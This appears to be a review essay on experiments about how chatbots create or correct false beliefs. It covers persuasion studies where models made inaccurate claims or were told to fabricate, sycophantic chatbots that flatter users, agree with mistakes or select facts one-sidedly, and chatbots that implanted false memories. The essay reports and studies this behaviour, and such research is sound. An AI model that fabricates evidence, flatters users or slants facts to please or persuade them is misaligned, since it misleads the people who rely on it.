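The study measured political attitudes, by asking whether participants agreed with a position, and did not record whether they believed the inaccurate claims they heard. It is useful for understanding systematic false belief because it shows what a chatbot built to persuade tells people.

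Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50 for accuracy, but the rate varied greatly with how the chatbot was trained and instructed. Of eight instructions, the one to concentrate on facts and evidence changed opinions most, by an average of 10.6 points. This compared with 8.3 points for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible, and instructions to tell stories or appeal to the person's moral values were also less effective. But under the facts and evidence instruction, only 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. For GPT-4.5, the same instruction lowered accuracy by 10 to 14 points.

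The table gives four other comparisons from the same project. In the second row, the team generated at least twelve possible replies at each turn, used a separate model trained on earlier conversations to predict which would shift opinion most, and sent that one.

| Change to the chatbot | Change in persuasion (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
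| Llama models, each reply chosen for predicted persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Llama models, trained on the most persuasive earlier conversations | +0.3 (may be chance) | +4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, told to fabricate information | −0.7 (may be chance) | −2.5 |

The last row shows that false claims were probably not what persuaded people. When the team told a model to make things up, its accuracy fell, but it became no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, more inaccurate claims were not associated with more persuasion once the team controlled for the total number of claims.

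The number of factual claims did correlate with persuasion, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more change in opinion. GPT-4o from March 2025 made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to concentrate on facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. At the accuracy rates above, that is very roughly 16 accurate and 10 inaccurate claims, compared with 8 and 2. One plausible reason for the lower accuracy is that a model asked for a great many supporting facts runs out of true ones, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test this.

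Chatbots with the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points. They made about 22 claims per conversation, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate, compared with about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average condition.

Making a model more persuasive does not always make it less accurate. Training on persuasive conversations made the Llama models more accurate without making them less persuasive. Among models that the team had fine-tuned in the same way, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy came from particular methods, and a developer who also rewarded accuracy might avoid some of it. But a campaign that cares only about winning people over has no reason to try. Experiments in ordinary use would have to test whether such a campaign could get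 people to sit through these conversations without paying them.

### Errors that favour one side

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for candidates in elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but claims for right-leaning candidates were substantially less accurate than claims for left-leaning ones, in all three countries and across different language models.

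The gap also held even though the chatbots were explicitly told to be truthful. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, attribute it to imbalances in what the models "know". If the models' training text contains more false claims supporting one side, a chatbot arguing for that side will repeat more of them. The automated fact-checker may also be biased, or rely on biased sources, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

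The pattern matters to the question of whether errors are systematic. A campaign could deploy the same chatbot with the same honest instructions for two candidates, and one candidate's audience would hear more falsehoods than the other's. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, though, the main outcome was political preference, and Nature Asia (2025) noted that participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them. The study does not show how many voters came to believe the false claims.

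Lin and colleagues also found that, of 27 rhetorical strategies, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. In the Canadian and Polish experiments, chatbots were far less persuasive when they were stopped from using facts.

### Correcting beliefs that people already hold

Researchers first had chatbots argue with participants about their own conspiracy theories as a way to correct false beliefs. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand recruited 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory and had them discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo, which was instructed to argue against it. Earlier attempts at correction had mostly produced modest effects, and the researchers suspected that those attempts had been too general. Committed believers often know a long list of supposed evidence, and two people may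 believe the same theory for different reasons, so a standard leaflet may not address either person's reasons. A chatbot can respond to whatever evidence the person brings up.

The effects were unusually large, at 0.79 and 1.15 SD in the two experiments, and they persisted in a retest two months later. The results counted against the common view that conspiracy believers don't respond to evidence, but did not show why the conversations worked. Participants might have deferred to a machine they saw as neutral, enjoyed being listened to, or been worn down by long replies.

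In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested possible causes by removing them one at a time. In the first experiment, 1,290 believers discussed their theory with GPT-4 under different conditions. Their initial belief averaged about 82 out of 100.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| Chatbot told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
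| Chatbot told to keep replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants told that it was a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the chatbot would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Chatbot told to persuade without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The chatbot still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to feeling. In 91% of these conversations, the chatbot used its first message to ask the participant to think about the people affected by the events, such as the victims of the September 11 attacks.

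A second experiment, with 903 people and GPT-5.2, included a control group, which the experiments with a misleading chatbot lacked. The control group chatted about an unrelated subject, such as whether cats or dogs make better companions. Their belief in their conspiracy theory fell by 1.4 points, compared with 14.6 points for people who had the standard conversation about their theory. Among participants who started above the midpoint of the scale, 23.1% of those who discussed their theory ended below it, compared with 1.5% of the control group. Most people who had the standard conversation therefore still thought their theory more likely true than false.

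A single written message that responded to the person's own reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found a larger benefit from conversation, which was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a static message. Their messages were about 200 words, much shorter than a conversation, which might account for some of the difference.

Removing facts also removed source citations and precise detail, so the experiment shows that these matter in combination but not which of them matters individually. It also did not vary whether the facts were true. In the misleading experiments, a chatbot that could invent evidence raised belief about as much as a correcting chatbot lowered it. Together, these results suggest that people respond to specific, relevant evidence whether or not it gives a fair picture. This helps people when the chatbot is accurate, but it also lets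 a chatbot use true statements to mislead people who are trying to reason well.

### Telling users that the chatbot is biased

If evidence is the main reason people change their minds, distrust of the chatbot might make little difference. Costello and colleagues found some support for this when they pooled their data with the 2024 experiments. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, but even those one standard deviation below average in trust lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group. However, a general lack of trust in AI is different from having a specific reason to suspect the chatbot one is using.

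*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested whether warning people about a chatbot's political bias makes it less able to correct their misconceptions. Each of the 2,144 American participants held at least one of six economic misconceptions, such as the belief that every job an immigrant takes leaves one less for a US citizen. They discussed it for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which was instructed to persuade them truthfully of the view that most academic economists hold. Before the chat, some participants read a warning that the chatbot's training data leaned toward the political party they opposed. A stronger version added political donations and statements by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

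Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, or 0.84 SD. With the stronger warning, it fell by 0.86 points, 28% less. Among people who had strongly agreed with the misconception, the share who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% without a warning to 22.1% with the stronger one. A neutral notice that AI systems may contain biases did not weaken the correction.

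In the transcripts, people who read the stronger version of the warning wrote more and argued more, rather than giving up on the conversation. This is what one would expect if the warning worked by making them defend their side.

This may not contradict the finding in *Just the Facts* that people changed their minds about as much when they knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them. That comparison could reliably detect only a loss of more than half of the effect, so a 28% loss could easily have gone unnoticed. It is also possible that people don't mind a chatbot trying to persuade them as long as they think it is on no one's side.

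Some of the 1.20-point drop in agreement may have happened without the conversations, because people chosen for agreeing with a statement tend to agree somewhat less when asked again. Every participant discussed their misconception with the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to measure this. Some of the statements also aren't plainly false. For example, the statement that the federal government, like a household, should cut spending when it faces financial difficulties is partly a judgement about policy. The effect of the warning doesn't depend on either point, because the researchers assigned the warnings at random.

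The experiment tested warnings only against a chatbot that was correcting people. The same distrust might protect users from a chatbot that was misleading them, but the warnings show how easily people can be led to distrust the wrong one. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true information and authentic photographs. They told Republicans about Altman's donations to Democrats, and Democrats about a million-dollar donation to President Trump's inaugural fund, and members of both parties became more likely to think that ChatGPT was biased against them.

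## Experiments with chatbots that were not told to mislead

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot which side of a conspiracy theory to argue, and so could raise or lower belief in it. An ordinary chatbot has no such instructions, but it may still mislead people by agreeing with their mistakes or by stating an error so fluently that they accept it. A writing assistant may also nudge people toward one side of an issue by suggesting how to finish their sentences. Researchers have run experiments on all of these, but most measured opinions, confidence or decisions, and few measured whether anyone came to believe something false.

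The results also depend heavily on what the chatbot is compared with. An agreeable chatbot can look harmful compared with one that argues with the user, even if it looks harmless compared with no chatbot.

### Who was right in a quarrel

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people recall a real conflict from their lives and discuss it with a chatbot for eight rounds. One version endorsed the person's conduct about as often as leading commercial chatbots do, while the other disapproved of it. Afterwards, people who had talked to the endorsing version were about one point more certain, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends.

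In two further experiments, 1,605 people imagined themselves in a quarrel from a Reddit forum where members vote on who was at fault. Each participant played the person the voters had blamed, but did not know about the verdict. A single endorsing reply made participants rate themselves more in the right than a disapproving reply did, by 2.0 points in one experiment and 1.5 in the other. Among the letters to the other person that Cheng and colleagues analysed, 75% of those written after a disapproving reply contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% of those written after an endorsing reply.

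The main outcomes were how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship. Who was in the right is a moral question, so these results concern stronger opinions and worse intentions rather than false beliefs. A quarrel also raises factual questions, such as what the other person meant. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention that person's point of view, but the main outcomes did not measure beliefs about such facts.

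The experiments also had no neutral chatbot. Cheng and colleagues tried neutral replies, but people often took them as approval. The one-point gap therefore combines any increase from endorsement with any decrease from disapproval. The difference between using a flattering chatbot and using none might be much smaller.

### Political opinions and self-image

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, using four political topics and four language models. Brief conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and conversations with a disagreeable one had the opposite effect. However, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the standard models in these experiments, which were not told to agree or disagree, did not affect attitudes.

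More extreme or more certain political attitudes are stronger opinions, not false beliefs, but the finding on self-image comes closer to a false belief. The sycophantic chatbots made people more inclined to think they were better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. People already tend to overrate themselves on such traits, and a short chat does not make anyone more intelligent. The group's self-ratings therefore probably became less accurate overall, though they can't show which individuals were wrong.

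Rathje and colleagues also separated two parts of sycophancy. The chatbot's validation made people enjoy the chats more, but its one-sided presentation of facts made their attitudes more extreme and certain. Selecting facts in this way also misled users in Chandra and colleagues' simulation.

A later experiment suggests that a chatbot changes users' opinions only if it is less agreeable than usual. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Each person discussed three proposals with their assigned version, such as making a four-day working week standard. One version had no special instructions. The other three were told, respectively, to put accuracy before agreement, to be supportive, and to agree with the user even at the expense of the facts.

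| Version | General knowledge questions answered correctly | Answers still correct after a simulated user kept pushing a wrong one | Discussions that made the person's opinion more extreme | Discussions that lowered the person's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 53.0% | 81.9% | 19.0% | 13.9% |
| No special instruction | 54.3% | 59.6% | 28.3% | 3.6% |
| Supportive | 53.6% | 44.7% | 28.0% | 7.0% |
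| Agree with the user | 53.6% | 8.7% | 26.4% | 9.7% |

The first two columns come from separate tests of the model and the last two from the conversations with participants. Opinions became more extreme about equally often with the ordinary version and with the two sycophantic ones. One likely reason is that the ordinary version was already sycophantic. The ordinary version sided with the user in 72 to 80% of cases on three sets of questions where a neutral model would do so half the time.

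The study had about 50 people per version, so it could easily have missed moderate differences. Even the difference in lowered confidence between the accuracy-first and ordinary versions is only suggestive, because the overall test across the four versions fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. The proposals, like Rathje and colleagues' political topics, had no true or false answer.

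### Decisions with and without a chatbot

Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a group that did not chat, which is needed to tell whether a sycophantic chatbot leaves people worse off than no chatbot. In March 2026 they gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, ranging from how much to share with a stranger to how much tax somebody owes. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided either on their own or after chatting for about three minutes with an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

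Without a chat, people who leaned opposite ways ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot closed about a fifth of that gap, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's side. The more sycophantic chatbot supported the user's side in 77% of the considerations it raised and left the gap about as wide as it was without a chat, so the extra agreement cancelled the benefit of the conversation. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

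People can converge on a wrong answer, so the tasks that had a correct answer, such as the tax bill, provide better evidence on false belief. On these tasks, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 SD. Participants also became more confident in their decisions. On average they had some reason to be, but the average does not show whether people who answered incorrectly also became more confident.

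*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* used a number puzzle to compare an ordinary chatbot with an impartial source of evidence, and the chatbot did badly. Conlon and Schwardmann instead compared a chatbot with no information. Information that leans toward the user's view can be better than no information and still much worse than a fair sample.

### Mistakes about a technical problem

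*Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues, 2025) measured false beliefs directly. In the experiment, 24 undergraduates with a basic knowledge of machine learning tried to fix two programs, each with four planted errors. They used a highly sycophantic chatbot for one program and a less sycophantic one for the other. Before and after each task, they rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true).

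With the less sycophantic chatbot, students moved toward the truth on statements they had initially got wrong, while with the sycophantic one they showed no significant movement. The sycophantic chatbot also led to worse decisions. Programs repaired with it achieved 5% of the possible improvement on average, compared with 49% for the less sycophantic one. One student asked the sycophantic chatbot a question based on a mistake, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several rounds trying to make the code run. The student said afterwards that they just follow the chatbot when they don't know.

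The effect was mostly on how confident students were in their beliefs. After adjusting for other factors, Bo and colleagues found no significant difference between the chatbots in the number of statements that students rated on the correct side of zero. By this count, a student who moves from −80 to −10 on a true statement is still wrong, even though the new rating is much closer to correct.

The sycophantic chatbot also seems to have left existing mistakes uncorrected more than it created new ones. The experiment had no group that worked without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether students would have corrected themselves. The less sycophantic chatbot had help that ordinary chatbots lack, because a hidden second model with access to the solutions described each student's misconceptions to it. The sycophantic chatbot received the same description but was instructed to agree anyway. Making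 an ordinary chatbot less sycophantic would probably help less, since it would often fail to detect the user's mistake.

### Whether users notice

Bo and colleagues asked the students afterwards whether the two chatbots had differed. Twelve of the 24 had noticed no difference, and another five mentioned differences such as formatting or depth of explanation. Only seven described something like agreeableness. Several of those who noticed a difference attributed it to their own questions. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful and reliable.

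People may take agreement as a sign of fairness. Rathje and colleagues' participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants often called the endorsing chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest". In one of their experiments, endorsement had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. Whether participants believed the reply came from a person or an AI made no significant difference, even though they trusted the AI less.

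Some users do notice when a chatbot is being sycophantic. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) analysed 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. One user tested ChatGPT by proposing weak business ideas, and it supported every one. Others put the same question to several chatbots, or found that rewording a question reversed the answer. These methods seem sensible, but the posts came from a search for complaints about flattery and similar behaviour, so they cannot show how many users never suspected anything.

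Conlon and Schwardmann compared three measures of sycophancy and found that the share of arguments on the user's side best predicted people's decisions, while flattery predicted them worst. Effusive praise, the sign that Reddit users mention most readily, may therefore be the wrong one to look for. A chatbot that stopped praising users but still chose its facts to suit them would be harder to recognize as sycophantic and perhaps no less misleading.

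### Fluency and misplaced trust

A chatbot can be sycophantic only when the user has a belief for it to agree with. People also ask chatbots about subjects on which they have no view, and a wrong answer may then convince them because it sounds right, as Kidd and Birhane warned. *Technological folie à deux* adds that a chatbot's expressions of certainty may reflect consistency and sycophancy more than accuracy.

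In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers with its explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. The model's internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than people's estimates did, so they contained information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. When the researchers changed the explanations to express doubt where those probabilities were low, people's estimates became more realistic.

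The false belief in this experiment is about the chatbot. It leads to a false belief about the world only when the chatbot's answer is wrong, so a more accurate chatbot causes fewer false beliefs about the world at the same level of trust. But users who have seen a long run of correct answers may stop checking, which would make the remaining errors harder to catch.

Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar tested whether a conversational style makes false health claims more believable, as McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. They told 477 people that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person sent it one question from a prepared set and received a wrong answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People who received a more conversational answer were more likely to find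 it credible. Because every answer was wrong by design, we can't tell whether a chatty style makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just makes them trust everything more.

Liao and Sundar also compared ways of encouraging people to check information. Some participants saw a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect. Some had to click a verification button to continue, some could choose whether to click one, and others had no button. The icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the choice did so. They may have been more sceptical to begin with, a problem that the compulsory button avoids.

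Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that people kept relying on a chatbot even when they had fact-checking tools. Some always checked its answers and others never did, and whether they checked depended on their characteristics. The value of an optional tool therefore depends on who uses it. A warmer chatbot also made people more likely to agree with its incorrect answers.

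Other experiments on a chatbot's manner had different results. Pak, Rovira and McLaughlin, in *Polite AI mitigates user susceptibility to AI hallucinations*, gave people a difficult quiz and found that a polite chatbot made them less susceptible to its errors. Cheng and colleagues found that a warm, human-like style did not significantly change how much an endorsing reply affected people's judgement of a quarrel. Warmth, politeness and chattiness are different things, and the tasks differed, so the studies do not support a general rule about friendly chatbots.

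Tone may matter more through its effect on what a chatbot says. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* compared warm models with the originals on the same questions, with and without a mistaken belief from the user. It measured how many more errors each model made when that belief was present, so questions that a model got wrong either way cancelled out. The main finding was that training for warmth can make a model less accurate and more likely to agree with a user's mistake. The study measured the models' answers, not anyone's beliefs, but it suggests that a developer who makes a chatbot friendlier may also make it wrong more often, a risk that readers' reactions to tone alone can't reveal.

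### Slanted help with writing

A writing assistant can influence people's opinions just by suggesting text. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had an assistant, built on the language model GPT-3, whose suggestions favoured one side. These participants' posts leaned toward that side, as did their opinions in a survey afterwards.

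Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues later ran two experiments with 2,582 people, who wrote about social issues with biased autocomplete suggestions. Attitudes again shifted toward the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. Warning people about it before or after they wrote did not reduce the shift. The information in the suggestions did not fully explain the effect. People may partly persuade themselves when they put an argument in their own post.

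By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison's warning about political bias made a chatbot less persuasive. This may be because the chatbot openly argued with participants, while an autocomplete suggestion gives the writer no argument to dispute.

The autocomplete experiments measured opinions rather than false beliefs, and the researchers deliberately slanted the assistant. The results show how a slanted assistant could affect its users, but they don't show whether commercial assistants are slanted in this way.

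### Chatbots against web search

The most direct test of whether ordinary chatbot use misinforms people is *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), by Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute. They first surveyed the British public about the 2024 general election and estimated that 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot in the week before it to find information relevant to their vote. They then ran randomised experiments in which 2,858 people researched political issues either with a chatbot or by searching the internet themselves. Using a chatbot increased people's political knowledge as effectively as searching did.

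Both methods raised belief in true statements and lowered belief in false ones, and by about the same amount. The result held across the issues, models and prompts that the researchers tried. Because the experiment measured belief in true and false statements, it is better evidence about systematic false belief than studies of political attitudes are.

Some people may have come away misled even though Luettgau and colleagues found an average gain. Their result is good evidence about people who want to learn about an issue, but weaker evidence about people who want support for a suspicion.

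### What decides the direction

How people phrase a question seems to matter more than its subject. In pilot sessions for *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo and colleagues found that open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" drew similar answers from both chatbots, because the questions revealed little of what the user believed. The researchers therefore had participants write down their suspicions first and encouraged them to start from those. Naveed and Fain found the same pattern in larger tests, where four versions of GPT-5.4-mini were about equally accurate on neutral questions but differed greatly once a simulated user started pushing wrong answers.

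Whether a chatbot's agreement harms users depends on what they already believe. Neither of Bo and colleagues' chatbots significantly changed students' confidence in beliefs that were already correct. An experiment may therefore find little wrong with a sycophantic chatbot if most participants start with correct beliefs, even if the chatbot fails everyone who doesn't.

So far, the type of subject has been a poor predictor of a chatbot's effect. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral decisions, or between those with a correct answer and those without one. The effect may depend on whether the chatbot has information the user lacks. The ordinary chatbot brought people closer together when it stated more facts and, on questions with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. A chatbot can look up how income tax works, but almost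 all its information about a quarrel comes from one of the two people involved.

Experience with chatbots may offer some protection. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly. Bo and colleagues estimated that sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs by about 22 points among lighter chatbot users and about 4 points among heavier users, but their sample of 24 is too small to rely much on this difference.

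Switching to another model is less likely to help. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models, including the leading ones of September 2026, and every one gave more arguments for the user's side than against it. They found no significant trend in this since 2024.

Instructing GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first improved it greatly, but users rated that version lower. Naveed and Fain's participants gave it 3.73 out of 5 for trust, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version, and found it less respectful and less satisfying. The instruction changed the chatbot's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so either change could explain the lower ratings. Users do not seem to want ever more agreement, however. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.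 If companies follow such ratings, they have little reason to make their chatbots either more or less sycophantic than they are now.

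## How long the false beliefs last and what removes them

Most of the experiments so far measured beliefs within minutes of the chat, which is too early to distinguish a lasting false belief from a passing impression. To find out whether a belief fades by itself, researchers can question the same people again days or weeks later. They need to retest the control group too, because people forget things and change their answers even if nobody has misled them. To find out whether a belief survives contrary evidence, researchers can correct it and ask for a new rating. None of the AI experiments in this section used both methods.

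### A witness questioned by a chatbot

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) was the first study to test whether talking to a language model can give people false memories. Its 200 participants watched a silent video of an armed robbery at a shop. Three of the four groups then answered 25 questions about it, five of which presupposed a false detail. One was about a security camera at the spot where the robbers "dropped off the car", although they had arrived on foot.

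One group answered on a survey form, another answered a chatbot that followed a fixed script, and a third talked to a chatbot built on GPT-4, which also commented on their answers. The control group skipped this stage. Everyone then said whether they had seen each of the five false details, and nearly all of them did so again a week later. The table gives the average share of the five details that people wrongly reported seeing.

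| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

Within a week, the gap in false-memory rates between the GPT-4 and control groups shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4, so by that measure about a third of the chatbot's effect had gone. The remaining gap was still statistically significant. The GPT-4 group's rate was no longer significantly higher than the rates in the survey and scripted-chatbot groups, although with fewer than 50 people per group, a real difference could easily have gone undetected. The gap with the control group shrank because that group's rate nearly doubled, while the GPT-4 group's hardly changed. Chan and colleagues suggest, based on the GPT-4 group's steady rate, that false memories from chatbots may be more stable than others.

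The control group's errors may have increased partly because of the test itself. One question was whether people had seen a robber with a tattoo, though no robber had one. A week later, someone might remember the tattoo from the question and think they had seen it in the video.

After a week, the GPT-4 group also scored higher than the control group on confidence in false memories, at 1.12 compared with 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 3. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the measure partly counts the number of false memories again. Any false memory scored at least 1, so an average of 0.68 must include zeros for details that people did not falsely remember.

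Chan and colleagues attribute some of the effect to sycophancy, but their chatbot also disagreed with a participant who doubted that any robber had a tattoo. It replied that this did not match its records, and the participant later reported having seen the tattoo. Participants also thought they were talking to a police chatbot, which may have given its comments extra authority. A chatbot that only agreed with people might do less damage. Being questioned by a chatbot isn't harmful in itself. Dando and Adam (2025), in *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, found that giving a first account to a chatbot helped witnesses remember events in later interviews.

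### Subtler distortions

Several of the same researchers then tested the effect of mixing small falsehoods into an otherwise accurate conversation. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. Some then read a GPT-4o summary of the article or discussed it with GPT-4o. Each summary or discussion was either honest or mixed false points with true ones. People who had the misleading discussion reported the most false memories of the article.

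According to the paper's abstract, misleading summaries also increased false memories, but *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that this increase was small enough to be due to chance. Conversation therefore seems to have misled people more effectively than summaries did, but each condition had only 36 people, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

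Pictures can have a similar effect. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2024), 200 people looked through 24 photographs, played Pac-Man for two minutes, and looked through the set again. For some of them, AI had altered 12 of the pictures in the second set, for example by adding a military vehicle. Participants then answered questions about the originals. Those who had seen the same photographs twice averaged 2.3 false memories out of a possible 12, compared with 3.8 for those who had seen altered pictures and 4.6 for those who had seen the altered pictures turned into short videos by AI. The second set was labelled "AI-enhanced image", but viewers could easily have taken this to mean better colours rather than different contents.

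False memories may be unusually hard to correct, because people who think they saw something treat it as first-hand evidence. Neither experiment tested this, since participants answered only once, in the same session.

### What remains after a correction

Psychologists knew long before chatbots that people may keep using a claim in their reasoning after learning that it is false. *The psychological drivers of misinformation belief and its resistance to correction* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2022) calls this the continued influence effect. Suppose someone reads that a warehouse fire began in a cupboard full of paint, and then that the cupboard was empty. They may accept the correction and still mention paint when asked why there was so much smoke. The correction has removed their explanation of the fire without giving them another. Research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs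 in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) suggests that corrections need to supply an alternative explanation to remove the influence effectively.

*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,223 people. Most of them read a misleading article by ChatGPT in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich eventually benefit everyone. The article made people agree more with statements based on the theory, whether the byline named ChatGPT or a human author. ChatGPT's own disclaimer that it can make mistakes had no significant effect. A longer warning before the article, about how AI text can mislead, reduced people's trust in AI but did not significantly reduce their reliance on the article.

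A correction after the article did significantly reduce the article's influence. It told participants that fact-checkers had found some of the arguments misleading, and it summarised the main criticisms of the theory. The reported test statistics imply that the correction removed a little over 40% of the article's effect, and that the warning and correction together removed about three quarters. Spearing and colleagues describe the combination as eliminating the influence, because the remaining effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero, but a study of this size can't rule out a small one. Participants also answered only minutes after reading, and some of the statements, such as that lower taxes on high earners would benefit all of society, are partly matters of opinion.

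People may rely on evidence they know to be fake. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a deepfake, a realistic AI-made video, of someone confessing to wrongdoing such as taking a bribe. About half of the viewers who had read a warning beforehand and agreed that the video was fake still cited its content as a reason for thinking the person guilty. However, the official in the bribery video and the bribe were both invented for the study, so participants may have treated the confession as part of a story they were supposed to accept.

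*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 1,250 people and a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. Again, a specific warning reduced but did not eliminate the video's influence. In both studies, the warning came before the video, so the results don't show how well a later retraction would work.

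### Correction by the chatbot that made the mistake

A correction can also change how much people trust the source of the error. In an experiment reported in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which then told them something false about health. Some heard that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron, and others that people who can't sleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry, or from a web page.

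| Source of the correction | Fall in belief (points on a 7-point scale) | Trust in Drew afterwards (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 |
| Expert chatbot | 3.00 | 4.79 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 |

The differences in belief could have been due to chance, but participants kept significantly more trust in Drew when it corrected itself. Some took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. In the expert group, one person decided that Drew had been friendly only to cover up its lies.

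Sen and Lee conclude that the three corrections worked equally well, but their tests covered only 102 people and could have missed a difference of most of a point. The experiment also had no uncorrected group, so some of the fall in belief might have come from asking people twice. Nobody rated the statements before Drew made them, so we can't tell how much Drew had raised belief in these already common misconceptions, or whether the corrections returned belief to its original level.

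Participants rated their trust in Drew only at the end, so self-correction may have either preserved trust or increased it. More trust doesn't necessarily benefit the user, since someone reassured by a chatbot's honesty may check its next answer less carefully.

Among people whom Drew corrected, those who had told it more about themselves changed their minds more. The other two groups showed no such pattern. If confiding in a chatbot causes this difference, the chatbot may be well placed to correct its own errors. But Sen and Lee told Drew when to admit its mistake, and a chatbot that keeps agreeing with the user is unlikely to do so unprompted.

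### How quickly beliefs and attitudes fade

Corrections wear off too. The best evidence comes from research on misinformation that didn't involve AI. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, people who had just read a false claim and a fact-check rated their belief at 1.92 on average, compared with 3.88 for people who had read only the claim. In groups tested after a delay, the averages were 3.82 with the fact-check and 5.06 without it. The benefit of the fact-check was smaller after the delay, at about 1.2 points instead of 2.0, and belief in the uncorrected claim was higher.

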